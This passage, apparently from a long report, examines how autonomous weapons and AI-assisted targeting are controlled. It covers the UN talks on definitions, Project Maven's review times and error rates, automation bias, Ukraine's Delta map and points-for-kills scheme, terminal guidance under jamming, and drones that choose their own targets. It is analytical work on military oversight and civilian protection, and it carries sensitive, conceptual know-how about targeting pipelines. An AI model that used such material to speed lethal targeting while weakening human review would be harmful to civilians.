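The usual reply to these objections is to restrict what the weapon can encounter. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for limits on an autonomous weapon's types of target, its duration and area of operation, and the situations in which it is used. According to Sari, these limits follow from the ICRC's view that people must assess every possible strike when they activate the weapon. A commander can realistically do this only if there are few possible strikes.

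Small changes to an order can greatly reduce civilian exposure to a weapon. Suppose a commander cuts a munition's search area from 10 km by 10 km to 2 km by 2 km, and its search time from two and a half hours to 15 minutes. The area is then 25 times smaller and the search 10 times shorter. If civilian traffic is evenly spread, the total time civilian vehicles are exposed to the weapon falls by a factor of 250. The munition will also miss more of its intended targets, so commanders may resist such limits.

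Limiting the type of target mostly helps with identification. The Harpy can attack only things that transmit, so a commander has less reason to worry about misidentification than with a drone that recognizes targets by shape. But the limit doesn't protect a clinic next to the target. To avoid hitting one, the commander needs to choose a place with no clinic in it, such as open sea or an evacuated front line, and to have recent evidence that it is still empty.

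A commander can also limit the number of engagements. If each attack has a 95 per cent chance of hitting the right kind of object, and the errors are independent, the chance that ten attacks are all correct is only about 60 per cent. But the errors may well not be independent, because software that mistakes one model of tractor for an armoured vehicle will probably make the same mistake with other tractors of that model. A limit of one attack, followed by a human review, gives people a chance to notice the mistake before another weapon repeats it.

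The difference between a class of targets and a specific group begins to disappear as the area and time allowed for an attack shrink. An order to attack any tank within 500 metres of a crossroads in the next five minutes describes a class, but it is also very nearly an order to attack four specific tanks if an analyst has just counted four enemy tanks there and nothing else. If nobody has looked at the crossroads, the order does not select any particular target.

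Sari thinks the ICRC is asking for something impossible. Nobody can finish verifying a target that the weapon has not yet found, so a rule that only humans may make the legal assessments would outlaw every autonomous weapon. Neither the ICRC nor most governments hold that all such weapons are unlawful. Sari would accept that a machine may carry out part of the verification. He finds nothing in article 57 that reserves these tasks for humans, although the people who plan and order the attack remain bound by the law.

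His reading fits the wording of the duty. But Sari's and the ICRC's approaches differ little in practice when the search area is small and well watched. A commander who has checked every vehicle in a square kilometre has checked whichever one the weapon chooses, unless another arrives. In a large or poorly watched area, Sari's approach allows the attack if the machine can reliably do its share of the verification, and requires the people responsible to ensure that it can. The ICRC's approach would rule out the attack because nobody could assess it beforehand.

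### The UN talks

Since 2014, governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Much of the work has gone into defining them. In 2019 a group of government experts listed autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target" among the essential characteristics of an autonomous weapon. By June 2026, the group's draft covered a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention.

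Replacing "or" with "and" narrows the definition. According to Sari, those who favour "and" want to exclude weapons such as homing missiles, which armed forces already use lawfully. Their opponents fear that if a weapon must perform all three functions to count as autonomous, it might fall outside the definition merely because a person rubber-stamps targets that a machine proposes. Sari would drop "identify" and read "select" broadly. He thinks the important question is which parts of the work people do and which they leave to the weapon.

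Under the June draft, a weapon can still count as autonomous if a person has determined "a set of potential targets" or their characteristics before launch, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". A March version mentioned only the "specific target(s)". Adding groups brought the draft closer to the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

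It is unclear how an approved list fits into this scheme. Suppose a commander approves twenty missile launchers, each photographed and checked, and sends a munition to attack whichever one it finds first. The launchers are arguably a specific group that people have determined, but they are also a set of potential targets from which the munition selects one. The Pentagon would probably choose the first reading, because it allows a semi-autonomous weapon to rank targets that an operator has selected, but a government that wanted strict rules could reasonably choose the second.

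For weapons that do count as autonomous, the draft requires human judgement and control but not constant, direct control. The right level depends on factors such as the situation and the weapon's capabilities. Several delegations called this too vague. The draft also requires a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of legal obligations. Sari points out that this could mean a person must make every legal assessment, or only be answerable for it. Under the looser reading, a commander's approval of a class of targets might suffice if the weapon were reliable enough.

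The treaty's members met for a review conference in the week of 16 November 2026. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relying on Reuters, reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument but failed to win consensus.

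Negotiators disagreed for hours over a few words before the talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Diplomats said some formal sessions had earlier been cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It still wants them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

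The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the result in 2028. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials think governments should prepare to negotiate elsewhere. Countries that want strict rules might then find it easier to agree on what counts as a specific group of targets. But their treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless those countries joined.

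## 2017–2025: Maven and the time left for review

Since 2017 the Pentagon has used software to help find targets under a programme called Project Maven. At first the software only labelled objects in drone video. It now supports the process from the first detection of a possible target to the commander's decision, so a small staff can consider far more targets in a day than a large one once did. How much control the commander's decisions provide depends on how long someone looks at each target and how readily they accept the software's output.

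### From drone video to one screen

The Pentagon had more video than its staff could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using software to do some of the watching. A startup trained a model for $120,000 that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme. The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, approved Project Maven in April 2017.

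The first users, special operations troops in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later got some value from it. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But more than half of the detections were still wrong, so the troops had good reason to check each one.

Google, which had supplied algorithms to Maven, let its contract lapse in 2019 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built most of the platform that became the Maven Smart System, and in 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the system supports targeting from detection to damage assessment.

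| Step | What the software does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks possible targets in satellite and drone images | Which algorithms to run, and whether each object is what the label says |
| Nomination | Puts the location and images into a digital request | Whether the object is worth proposing |
| Weapon pairing | Helps staff match the target with a munition and a firing unit | Whether that weapon suits the target and its surroundings |
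| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | Whether the strike is lawful, useful and worth the risk |
| Assessment | Stores reports of the damage | Whether the strike worked and whom it harmed |

Maven displays potential targets outlined in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike sites such as schools and hospitals outlined in blue, on a single map, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg.

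Much of the time Maven saves is in moving information. Without it, staff collect data, match munitions to targets and seek permission by hand. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says that passing on targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes less than a minute. This need not shorten anyone's review. Vetting and validation are harder to speed up because someone still has to judge whether a building is a military objective and whether the expected harm would be excessive. A shared screen lets reviewers see the file sooner, but they see the same images and labels as the first analyst. Their agreement may therefore add little as a second opinion, as in Belgrade, where reviewers checked the coordinates against a copy.

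### Twenty soldiers and a staff of two thousand

The corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images of the corps' base in North Carolina, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, according to C4ISRNET. The tank was in the open, which made it easy to find.

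The results were much better by the time of Probasco's research, between June 2023 and February 2024. She reports that about 20 people in the corps' targeting cell could match the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The comparison is useful but rough, because the 2003 cell was fighting a real war while the corps was running exercises. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* notes that the 2003 cell covered a wide area and numerous targets. Probasco interviewed people who had built or used the system and watched one development exercise, but she gives no error rate for either cell. She says General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the developers' progress by the efficiency of targeting, which does not measure the quality of the decisions.

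Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* gives this as one decision every 3.6 seconds. Twenty people sharing this work would have 72 seconds for each decision if one person could make it alone, or 24 seconds if three people had to agree.

Reported workloads have been lower than that, though they are rising. Kraus writes that in 2022 the corps passed 70 possible targets to Ukraine on some days and 267 on its busiest. GZERO Media (2026), relying on Manson, puts the system's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Those models speed up the work around the decision but don't find the targets in the images. Five thousand a day is one every 17 seconds, but to "process" a target could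 mean anything from displaying it to approving a strike, so the figure is not a count of approvals.

The published accuracy figures are older and come from tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps' own analysts. The summary doesn't give separate figures for missed objects and wrong labels. The difference matters because a reviewer can reject a bus that the software has labelled as a missile launcher, but will probably never see a launcher or a child that it failed to mark.

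Accuracy also depends on where the software is used. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, says that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Developers retrained them, sometimes overnight, and normally updated the system in 90-day cycles, so a figure from 2024 may be a poor guide to the accuracy of the software in use two years later.

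In one case in Probasco's study, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and asked the developers to improve it. They could notice this only because they were comparing its output with what they could see for themselves, which takes time.

### Twenty seconds or twenty minutes

According to Manson, US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Staff may have prepared many of the target files long before. But suppose they had to review all 1,000 within that day, with one reviewer for each target.

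| Time per target | Staff-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | Whether the picture fits the label, and whether the map shows a protected site nearby |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 5 | Also the date of the picture, and one earlier picture |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 42 | Also where the location came from, whether the sources are independent, what else is known about the building, and whether the casualty estimate is plausible |

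Suppose the software marks a warehouse as an ammunition depot. Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly spent 20 seconds on some reviews, which is long enough to see that lorries are standing outside the warehouse. A reviewer with 20 minutes might discover that the picture is five months old, that both reports of ammunition came from one informant, and that an aid agency has since listed the building as a shelter. Neither review is long enough for new surveillance, and learning who sleeps in a house can take days.

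The longer review would need surprisingly few people. Fourteen could do it working without a break, or 42 in shifts, which is about 2 per cent of the staff of the 2003 cell. If an analyst, a lawyer and an intelligence officer each spent 20 minutes on every target, the force would need 125 people in shifts. Experienced lawyers and analysts are scarce, but an army that has replaced 2,000 staff with 20 could probably find some. A commander who allows only 20 seconds for a review has therefore chosen speed, and a shortage of staff doesn't fully explain that choice.

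Finding enough time for review is harder for the person who approves the strikes. A commander who considered all 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping would have 86 seconds for each. Realistically, the commander would have to delegate approvals or approve targets in batches, and approving fifty targets at once mostly means approving the process that produced them.

Urgent targets also make the review workload uneven. If 100 detections arrive in one hour and each needs a 20-minute review, the force needs 34 reviewers for that hour but may need only a few for the rest of the night.

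More time for review helps only if somebody asks the right question, and the reviewers of the Belgrade file did not ask it in about three weeks.

### Accept, accept, accept

Manson interviewed an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but later came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little insight into why the software had flagged them. His speed did no harm if every target was an obvious tank, but he might have accepted a tractor just as quickly.

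Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its record justifies. The US Army had an early warning of it in 2003, when its Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two allied aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the crews had learned to trust the system. It had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and training relied more on rote drills than on practice in judgement.

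In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an attack on a track that the system had wrongly identified. Automation bias was only part of the explanation. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that a series of human and machine failures had contributed, including unsuitable displays and software.

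The US Navy trained the crews of Aegis, a similar air-defence system, to rely more on their own judgement, which also has risks. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, reported a military aircraft descending.

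Accidents can't show how often people defer to machines, because nobody investigates the cases where deferring did no harm. Horowitz and Kahn tried to measure this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), with an experiment on about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds they did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each identification. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

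Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers and the advice was wrong half the time, so the adviser should have disagreed with them in about half of those rounds. They therefore probably switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

People's knowledge and experience of AI moderately affected how likely they were to switch after advice from an algorithm. The predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Telling people that the algorithm had been extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after an algorithm's advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got every round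 right.

These results don't show that an army targeter would accept a quarter of bad nominations. The participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, hardly better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. "Switching" also includes changes that corrected a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do such a task and that there was no reason to expect them to differ. The second claim seems doubtful for analysts who identify vehicles every day, and the researchers suggest further work with people directly involved in national security.

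Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased, which is encouraging for training.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but also made less effort when the AI was confident. Fact-checking is very different from targeting, but if targeters behave similarly, they will look least carefully at the software's confident detections, including the wrong ones. The best policy in the study was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Because a wrong answer can kill someone, that policy would be risky for strikes unless the software's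 confidence scores were very reliable.

Opinion surveys measure what people want rather than how they act. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) also surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, though not the same nine, and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every country. A person who sincerely wants a human to make the decision may still follow the machine's suggestion when given seven seconds to decide.

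### Time for checking

Supporters of these systems argue that software can protect civilians by doing the tedious work. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said his forces had left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Some of that information may have been evidence that a target was wrong.

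Palantir has shown one way to use the time left for review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software that makes operators search for schools, hospitals and homes within a chosen distance of a target. The search always includes the no-strike list, but that list can be out of date, so Palantir wants to add phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. Such a search might have found the Chinese embassy's new address in Belgrade. But commanders choose the distance, the data and the number of searches, so a hurried staff could meet the requirement with a narrow search of old records.

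One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the Pentagon had put its AI on drone video sooner. Maven played no part in that strike. Software might well have noticed the child whom the analysts missed. An object detector would have been less likely to correct the underlying mistake, since it could have labelled the white Toyota correctly without revealing that the driver was an aid worker.

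Speed can also make a strike more accurate by giving the target less time to move. In the earlier example of the radar truck, one truck in five drove off within 45 minutes. If trucks leave at a steady rate, about 95 per cent will still be there after 10 minutes and 86 per cent after 30. Suppose the analyst is 80 per cent sure of the truck's identity after 10 minutes and 95 per cent sure after 30. The chance of finding the right truck in place is then about 76 per cent at 10 minutes and 82 per cent at 30, so the extra checking is worth the delay. It wouldn't be if the truck were likely to leave within minutes. The argument for haste is much weaker for a building, which doesn't move, though the people inside may change.

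Commanders decide whether their force spends the time it saves on checking or on more targets. An unnamed defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using speed to gain an advantage brings "a much higher risk for civilians". Deptula, the retired general who criticised the zero-casualty limit, said planners had told him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. There is room to shorten that without reducing a review to seconds, but he blamed the delay on policy restrictions, which faster software would not remove.

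Records of each review could show how the time was used, but they would need to include how long the reviewer spent, what they opened and whether they rejected the target. If reviewers rejected only 1 per cent of nominations and later investigation showed that 10 per cent of all nominations were wrong, the reviewers would have missed at least 90 per cent of the errors.

A trial during an exercise such as Scarlet Dragon, whose organisers know which tanks are inflatable decoys, would be better still. Staff could hide 100 false targets among 1,000 nominations and randomly assign reviewers to spend 20 seconds or 20 minutes on each. If the hurried reviewers caught 30 of the false targets and the others caught 90, the shorter review would miss 70 instead of 10. If both groups caught 90, the extra time would have made very little difference.

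## 2022–2026: Ukraine's drone war

US doctrine assumes that a staff builds a file on each target and a commander approves it. On the Ukrainian front, a few people in a bunker may find a vehicle, identify it and send a drone at it within minutes. Ukrainian forces report thousands of hits a day, far more than a central board could review, so local commanders hold much of the authority to strike. Headquarters influences their choices partly by rewarding units more for some targets than for others.

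### A marker on a shared map

Ukrainian units share targets through Delta, software that puts drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on one digital map. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes an attack that began when a red frame on a screen marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates, and a marker that every nearby unit could see appeared on the map. Within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and the video to drone teams from two other units.

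Software can also propose the target. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American assistance mission for Ukraine, describes the procedure in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. An AI platform called Avengers searches drone video and flags probable vehicles. A person checks the image and classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, for example as "howitzer", "car" or "unknown", then publishes it to the map with the image, time, coordinates and their own user name. The commander responsible for the area usually has delegated authority to attack and can use any available weapon. In another Modern War Institute account, analysts compare the video with other intelligence before marking the position, and a battle captain reviews the target before sending a drone.

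A Delta module called Target Hub shows which units can reach a target and prevents two from attacking it at once. Ukraine's 8th Corps said Target Hub replaced written reports that sometimes took three days to go up the chain of command and produce a decision, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*. An officer in another corps told Méheut and Konovalova that the time from reporting a position to firing the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to three to five minutes.

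Much of this saving comes from dropping paperwork. The shorter route has one advantage for accuracy, because a crew about to attack can message the person who saw the vehicle and ask whether it is still there or why somebody changed its label. In the Belgrade case, none of the file's reviewers asked its author how he had found the location. But a wrong label on a shared map reaches every nearby crew at once, and a crew with only three minutes to act may not ask about it.

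The number of objects on the map also limits how much anyone can check. According to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, troops add more than 8 million objects every month, or about three a second. Many of these are presumably not targets, but no headquarters could examine even a small fraction of them. The Modern War Institute reports the ministry's claim that Avengers finds 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes. That figure doesn't measure how often Avengers labels a civilian van as a military one, and the person who publishes the marker has to catch such mistakes.

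### Paying for hits

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, has much the same effect as a ranked target list. Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online market. Khomenko's *Ukraine Launches Point-Based Rewards for Drone Operators* cites an April 2025 Politico report on the plan. More than 400 units have since used points to order over 500,000 drones, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

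The current values are classified, but officials and newspapers have published some earlier ones. The table's figures for early 2026 come from Verkkouutiset's *Ukraina muutti droonitaistelun peliksi*, a Finnish summary of a Telegraph report, and the older ones come from SOFX's *Ukraine Turns Drone Strikes Into a Game With New Digital Points System*.

| Confirmed result | Points in early 2026 | Earlier value |
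|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 12 | First 2, then 6 |
| Soldier wounded | 8 | Unknown |
| Drone pilot hit | 25 | Unknown |
| Soldier captured with the help of a drone | 120 | A tenth as much |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 40 in spring 2025 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | 50 | Up to 50 in spring 2025 |
| Helicopter destroyed | 100 | Unknown |

Headquarters adjusts the point values as the war changes. Officials doubled the reward for killing or gravely wounding a soldier in autumn 2025, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* (2026). By then, Russia had been pulling its vehicles back from the front and relying more on small groups of infantry. The reward for a prisoner rose tenfold when Ukraine needed more of them for exchanges. Verkkouutiset reports that the points for armoured vehicles fell as they became easier to hit, though the published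 value of a tank is the same in both periods.

A change in point values can redirect a crew without an order. Suppose the crew has one drone, a one-in-five chance of destroying a tank under trees and a four-in-five chance of killing a soldier in the open. Destroying the tank earns 40 points, so attacking it is worth 8 points on average. Attacking the soldier is worth 4.8 points on average when a kill earns 6, and 9.6 when it earns 12. A crew that followed the points would switch from the tank to the soldier when the value of a kill rose from 6 to 12.

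It is hard to tell how far real crews behaved this way. In December 2025, units recorded 33,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded and more than 100,000 targets hit, about a third more than in November. In April 2026, defence officials counted more than 35,200 soldiers killed or wounded. But The Washington Post notes that Russian losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less foliage to hide in, and that Russia was sending infantry forward in large numbers. Both would have raised the totals even if the points had stayed the same.

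The ministry describes its June 2026 figure of just over 200,000 as drone strikes, but the total includes attacks on shelters and Russian drones that Ukrainian forces shot down. Nearly all these numbers come from the Ukrainian government.

To claim points, a unit uploads at least two videos per claim to Delta. The Washington Post describes one pair from April 2026, which it could not independently verify. In the first, from the attack drone, a Russian soldier sees the drone coming, throws his hands above his head and starts to run before the picture cuts out. The second, from a surveillance drone, shows his body in a field. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking a soldier who clearly shows that he intends to surrender and does not try to escape. This man may have been surrendering or only panicking, and the pilot had moments to decide. A reviewer who awards points by the type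 of target and the result does not have to determine whether the man was surrendering. The high value of a prisoner does give units a reason to accept a surrender when they can.

Artem Bielenkov, the chief of staff of Ukraine's 412th drone brigade, told the Telegraph that the scheme works but that soldiers have missions besides chasing points. He thinks the scoreboard sometimes measures intensity instead of effectiveness. A crew that watches a river crossing all day may do more for a battle than one that kills three soldiers elsewhere, but it would earn nothing under a scheme that paid only for strikes. According to its *Updated e-Points system*, the ministry has since added rewards for reconnaissance, which probably helps.

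Restraint is harder to reward, because a crew that lets a car pass when the driver might be a civilian has no hit to film. Units also have no reason to submit film of their mistakes. Ukraine collected about 820,000 reports on strike results in a year, a far larger record than American critics of civilian harm ever had. But if units file only the attacks they are proud of, the record can't show how often crews misidentify a target. To measure that, an auditor would have to draw attacks at random from the full video archive.

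### The last 500 metres

Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone without guidance usually crashes or misses. Terminal guidance, also called last-mile autonomy, lets the drone finish an attack the pilot has started.

The pilot flies the drone towards a known position, watching through its camera. When the target appears, the pilot marks it on the screen. The software stores that part of the image, looks for it in each new frame and steers to keep the drone pointed at it. If jamming then cuts the link, the pilot's screen goes blank but the drone flies on and explodes at the target. The Lupynis drone, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, hands control to its onboard computer for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

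A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds. If the link is down, the pilot can learn nothing more about the target after lock-on. In those 18 seconds, a soldier can climb out of the targeted vehicle with his hands up, or a cyclist can ride up beside it. Far less can change than in the 25 minutes of the radar truck example.

While the link works, a pilot who sees a reason to abort may still be able to steer away. Once it fails, nobody can abort. Jamming used to stop many attacks, including some that a pilot might have regretted. Terminal guidance was built to let drones complete their attacks despite jamming, so it also removes this accidental protection.

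The software can also lose the target. According to the Modern War Institute, experienced Ukrainian pilots often prefer to fly the final approach by hand because they hit more often that way. A skilled pilot can follow a partly hidden target and notice when the tracker has locked onto the wrong feature. Crews need the tracker most when the drone is jammed, but nobody can notice such an error then.

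Some guidance systems adjust the pilot's aim point as well as following the image he marked. A pilot with the call sign Mex, from Ukraine's 58th brigade, said his system had been trained on cars and motorcycles. If he set an aim point two or three kilometres from a car, it would adjust to the car, according to The Telegraph India's *‘No way without AI’*. He credited it with a hit at 20 kilometres on what appeared to be a Russian tank. This correction is harmless when only one vehicle is in view, but if there are two, the software may pick the one the pilot didn't mean, and the pilot may not know until a surveillance drone films the wreck.

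Fibre-optic drones are another way to avoid jamming. They trail a thin cable that carries the video and commands, so the pilot can normally watch and steer until impact. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), they made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, up from about a fifth earlier. A commander who wants to keep the power to abort can therefore use them instead of terminal guidance, at least within the cable's reach.

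### What the makers claim

Soldiers and outside observers confirm that both sides routinely use terminal guidance, but many claims about its performance come from people who sell or promote it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective" but gave no measurement to support this. Dozens of Ukrainian units use his drone, which is more informative than his claim but doesn't show how often the drone hits.

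Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. This increase does not show how many such strikes there were. In the ministry's tests that month, a drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, lock on and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry said that a human decides whether to use the technology. This is a weaker assurance than saying that a human picks each target, since a pilot could switch the system on and leave it to find the vehicle.

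In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) interviewed Ukrainian drone makers for Military Times after an American missile hit a school in Iran. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told her that the operator always commands the final strike, "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Air Force Times, which carried the same article, reports that every other Ukrainian drone company she spoke to gave the same assurance.

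Matviyuk did not mention an approved target list, a required level of certainty or a limit on expected civilian deaths. The army units that buy his drones may well set such criteria, and a manufacturer might not know them. But the only safeguard he described was the operator's last command. If the drone is jammed, the operator has to give that command at lock-on, and a civilian might appear in the seconds that follow.

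He also said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is compatible with the ministry's figure of 70 per cent for Avengers, which covers only equipment visible in the video. He thought autonomous targeting worked well in large offensives against targets in the open, and he wants to reduce the operator's role over time. For now, camouflage gives a manufacturer a commercial reason to keep the human operator. That reason will weaken if the software becomes able to detect camouflaged targets, but the need to protect civilians will remain.

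### Drones that search for themselves

A few drones have reportedly chosen what to attack with no pilot in contact. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that ten quadcopters, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, flew towards the front near Bakhmut in about 2024 and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays the story from New Scientist, calls it a one-off test, says that Kyiv has not confirmed it, and adds that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. If the account is right, location was the only criterion for attack, and nobody had to establish that a particular person was a soldier because the planners had assumed that everyone there was.

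There is better evidence that the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia chose its own target, though most of it comes from Ukrainian officials and investigators, as reported in one New York Times investigation. The attack involved about six drones, which had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none transmitted radio signals. The onboard computer was unencrypted, so specialists could read the code that specified what its makers had trained it to attack, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The drone did not reach the petrol station's propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building, hit it and exploded beside people sheltering there.

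Whether the operators "selected" a target by sending the drones to a petrol station is part of the old dispute over whether choosing a class or group of targets counts as selection. There were clear practical gaps in control, though, because without a link to the drones nobody could confirm what they had found, see who was nearby or call them off.

Ukrainian intelligence says another Russian model, the V2U, also selects its own targets, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Andreasen writes that systems which search, select and attack without help are still uncommon.

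### From the tree line to the town

Most civilians have left much of the front. The zone in which drones can hit almost anything that moves is now 18 to 24 miles wide, according to The Washington Post. A figure in a trench there is almost certainly a soldier, so a quick look may give a drone crew a high degree of certainty, and the expected civilian harm is often close to zero.

The same rules of thumb become dangerous as the drones fly further. If the zone extends equally on both sides of the front, it reaches 14 to 19 kilometres into each side's territory. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was 14 kilometres from the front. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, describes newer Ukrainian drones that fly 30 to 200 kilometres to attack Russian supply lines and home in on their targets semi-autonomously. At that distance, a lorry may be carrying civilian goods rather than ammunition.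 Pilots who learned at the front to treat anything on the road as hostile need a different standard for these attacks, which guidance software trained on lorries cannot provide.

Russian drones have also attacked vehicles on Ukrainian supply roads. In July 2025, a Ukrainian soldier quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* said drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, forcing troops to carry supplies on foot. Attacks on military traffic are lawful, but civilians fleeing a town may use the same road.

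In the southern city of Kherson, across the Dnipro river from Russian forces, drones have struck civilians in a pattern that misidentification does not explain. Belkis Wille of Human Rights Watch told the news outlet Meduza in 2025 that her organisation had analysed 45 drone attacks there in detail and concluded that the targets were civilians and civilian property. Researchers interviewed victims and witnesses, visited the area in November 2024, looked for military targets nearby and verified videos that the attackers had posted online. The attacks were concentrated in two riverside areas, where they destroyed shops and drove residents out. The UN human rights office separately found that drones had become one of the main threats to civilians in Ukraine, and that 62 per cent of such attacks since the full-scale invasion had taken place in the Kherson region.

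An operator with a working camera and link can identify a target more reliably than an autonomous drone, and can call off the attack at the last moment. If Human Rights Watch is right, operators in Kherson used that ability to find civilians. In that case, a higher certainty threshold would not have protected a shopkeeper whom the operator already knew to be a civilian. Protecting him required commanders to forbid such attacks and punish the crews that made them.

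## 2023–2026: Israel's campaign in Gaza

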